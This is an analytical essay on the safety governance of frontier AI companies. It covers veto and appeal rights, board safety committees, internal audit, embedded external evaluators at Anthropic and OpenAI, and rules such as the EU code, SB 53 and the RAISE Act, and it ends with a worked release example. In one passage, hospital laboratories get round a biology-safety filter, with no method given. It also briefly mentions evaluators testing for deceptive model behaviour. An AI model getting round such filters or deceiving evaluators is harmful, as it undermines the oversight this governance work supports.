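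A reviewer who expects only blame may use a veto too often, as in the voting example. A company might also respond by appointing someone who never says no. An appeal to the board can correct the first problem, and giving the board control over the appointment can reduce the second.

A right of appeal can also work without a veto. Schuett and colleagues recommend a direct channel from an ethics board to the directors, ideally to a dedicated risk committee. They suggest the ethics board could also help whistleblowers. In their example, an engineer finds a severe flaw in a model, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to dismiss the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could discuss confidential details with the ethics board without disclosing them to outsiders. That would be useful at a company like OpenAI, which said it had dismissed three safety staff over their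 handling of sensitive information.

Few employees want to go over their manager's head, and those who do may suffer for it later. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a badly run whistleblowing channel could easily make things worse. A company could make appeals to the board automatic, so that they don't depend on an employee's courage. Whenever the chief executive rejected the committee's advice, the directors would receive the committee's own report, not a summary by the executives.

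### A board committee for safety

The directors who hear an appeal may not be independent, because investors in a typical startup take seats on its board and can use them to influence pay, budgets and the hiring and firing of senior managers. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose changing corporate law to require a board-level AI Safety Committee at AI startups. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and argue that legislation should address the problems that led these companies to create unusual governance structures, which have conflicts of their own.

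OpenAI has a safety committee, and its directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety issues, but both arrangements exist because of the company's own decisions and its agreements with two attorneys general. A law would cover companies that never needed an attorney general's consent, and it would be harder to renegotiate when a company wanted to raise money. A law restricted to startups would leave out Google and Meta, although their boards face similar decisions.

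The events of November 2023 are a serious objection to relying on directors. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman. But investors and employees pressured the board, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and most of the directors had gone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority, but the people who could take the company's knowledge elsewhere had much of the real authority.

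Delaying a model is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so directors may find it easier to defend. Kolter testified that nobody resisted the SSC's two formal requests for delay, which gives this view some support. Ellul and Yerramilli provide modest evidence from banks, where they linked lower risk to an index that included active risk committees. A safety committee would still need its own staff.

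### Internal audit

Schuett's 2023 article on frontier developers proposes an internal audit function that would look for safety practices that do not work, give the board an accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Auditors would not decide on releases. They could compare the testing planned for several past releases with the testing the company did, or count how often leaders had rejected the reviewers' advice. This could reveal pressure from launch dates, which is hard to see in any single decision.

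There is little evidence that internal audit reduces risk, and Schuett accepts that auditors add friction and that much depends on their ability. An audit after release adds little delay, and letting the board hire and dismiss the chief auditor partly protects against capture by senior management. Finding people who understand both auditing and frontier models may be harder. An ethics board could do some of this work, but Schuett and colleagues doubt that part-time members would have enough time.

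### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors do not depend on the company for promotion, and they can start work well before a launch. But until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late testing could not have caught failures such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot judge from the model alone. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

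Anthropic began giving a team from METR such access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff received company equipment and office space.

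On November 16, OpenAI announced a similar programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has published detailed terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as has Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people on site, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto; METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings |
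| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected safety tests and records of earlier runs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

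METR's first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Preventing that is a legitimate commercial interest, and possibly a safety interest too, but the redactions leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR could at least list the important evidence that it was and was not able to discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

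OpenAI's terms restrict conversations as well as documents. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), when an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who feared a product chief's reaction might not come forward under these terms.

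Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

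The assessors are also less independent of OpenAI than the auditors in Gujarat were of the plants they audited. OpenAI chose the assessors, approves Transluce's individual staff, and decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

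If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to executives and then to the SSC, or raise its concerns with the SSC directly. The SSC will also receive the full, unredacted report. OpenAI's frameworks do not describe an equivalent right for SAG members whose advice leadership rejects.

None of these published terms gives an assessor power over a release. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles also ask assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible if publishing a flaw would help attackers. But if the company launches the model before the report is published, the public will learn of the findings too late to affect the release decision.

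### What current rules require

None of the main rules for frontier developers bars sales, marketing or product leaders from serving on an internal safety review body. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest. Developers can use it to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The code requires companies to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models: owning the risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing the process, and providing assurance that the process works. This closely resembles the three lines model, with the board added. Companies must give the people responsible adequate resources, and should give staff who assess risks enough independence to do so without bias.

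The code also describes an arrangement that the EU will presume to be sufficient. Executives who run research or product development, such as a head of product, own the risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks, and must not also be responsible for research or product development. A committee of the board or another independent body oversees both.

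Much like a witness design, this gives the head of product a duty to manage the danger but not the job of checking that work. However, a company can satisfy the code in other ways. The restriction applies to one senior monitor and does not prevent a product leader from joining a committee that advises on releases. The code also does not directly address a head of sales, whose job does not usually create the risk.

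California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it, how they review risks and safeguards when deciding on a release, and how they use outside assessors. The law does not specify who may sit on a review committee, so a company could include product managers and still comply, provided its framework did not rule them out.

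SB 53 gives safety staff a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. Large developers must let employees who work on critical safety risks report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must give them monthly updates. They must also share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though an officer or director accused in a report is not entitled to receive it. But if a launch is six weeks away when an employee reports a danger, the board might not see the report until weeks after the launch.

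New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it focuses on whether a company publishes and follows its own safety rules, and does not require reviewers to be commercially independent.

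The White House accord of September 2026 covers more of the structure but has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord specifies independence for the last two layers but not for the internal team, so a product leader could apparently join it.

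In December the six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

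President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If other signatories do the same, a narrow pilot with a friendly evaluator might count as an external audit. The minimum standards due in January could prevent this if they define independence, including from the product team.

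### One release under two designs

The company discussed earlier wants to launch a new language model in six weeks. The model is rated High for biology, and its main protection is a filter that already runs on the company's current product. In the units of the voting example, the launch would bring a benefit of 10 and a disaster would bring a loss of 1,000. The filter is as likely to work as not, and the risk of disaster is 0.5% if it works and 7.5% if it doesn't. A month of testing would show whether it works, at a loss of 1. Repairing a bad filter would take most of a year.

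For the public, releasing now still has an expected value of −30. Testing first and releasing only if the filter works is worth 1.5, which is half of the 5 gained from a safe launch, minus the loss from the month's delay.

In the first design, the head of product is a witness, the committee advises and the chief executive decides.

1. The five members write down their estimates before the hearing, and the average risk is 4%.
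2. The head of product brings logs showing that some hospital laboratories have found a way round the filter. Nobody knows whether a malicious user could do the same.
3. The head of product leaves, and the members unanimously recommend a month of testing.
4. The chief executive, who counts only a tenth of the loss, expects a value of 6 from releasing now. Testing would reduce this to 5, because the chief executive would release the model whatever the result. The launch goes ahead.

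The hearing gave the committee better information but did not change the outcome, though it could have if the product team had offered a quick repair. If the engineers could fix the filter in one extra month after the test showed what was wrong, the chief executive would expect a value of 8 from testing and repairing, compared with 6 from releasing immediately, and would accept the delay. In this case, a product leader who can promise a quick fix has more influence over the decision than five advisory reviewers.

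In the second design, the safety lead must sign off on the release. The chief executive can appeal to a safety committee of the board, which also sets the lead's pay. The repair again takes most of a year.

1. The safety lead asks for the logs. The head of product might prefer to withhold them, since they could lead to a veto, but without them the lead will not sign.
2. The lead refuses to sign until the company has tested the filter.
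3. The chief executive appeals. The directors read both sides' reports, apply a limit of 1% that the board set before it knew about this model, and reject the appeal because the estimated risk is 4%.
4. The company runs the test. If the filter fails, the risk is 7.5% and the model stays unreleased.
5. If the filter works, the risk is 0.5% and the lead should sign. A lead who fears blame may still refuse, but the directors can now uphold an appeal.

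The limit matters in the last step because, without a stated level of acceptable risk, directors with a duty to consider safety alone could not weigh the benefit of 10 against the expected harm of 5, and might block a release worth making. With the limit, this design achieves the better value of 1.5, but with at least one appeal and a month's delay. The chief executive could most easily avoid the process by calling the new model a minor update that needs no signature, so the safety lead would also have to decide which releases count as new.
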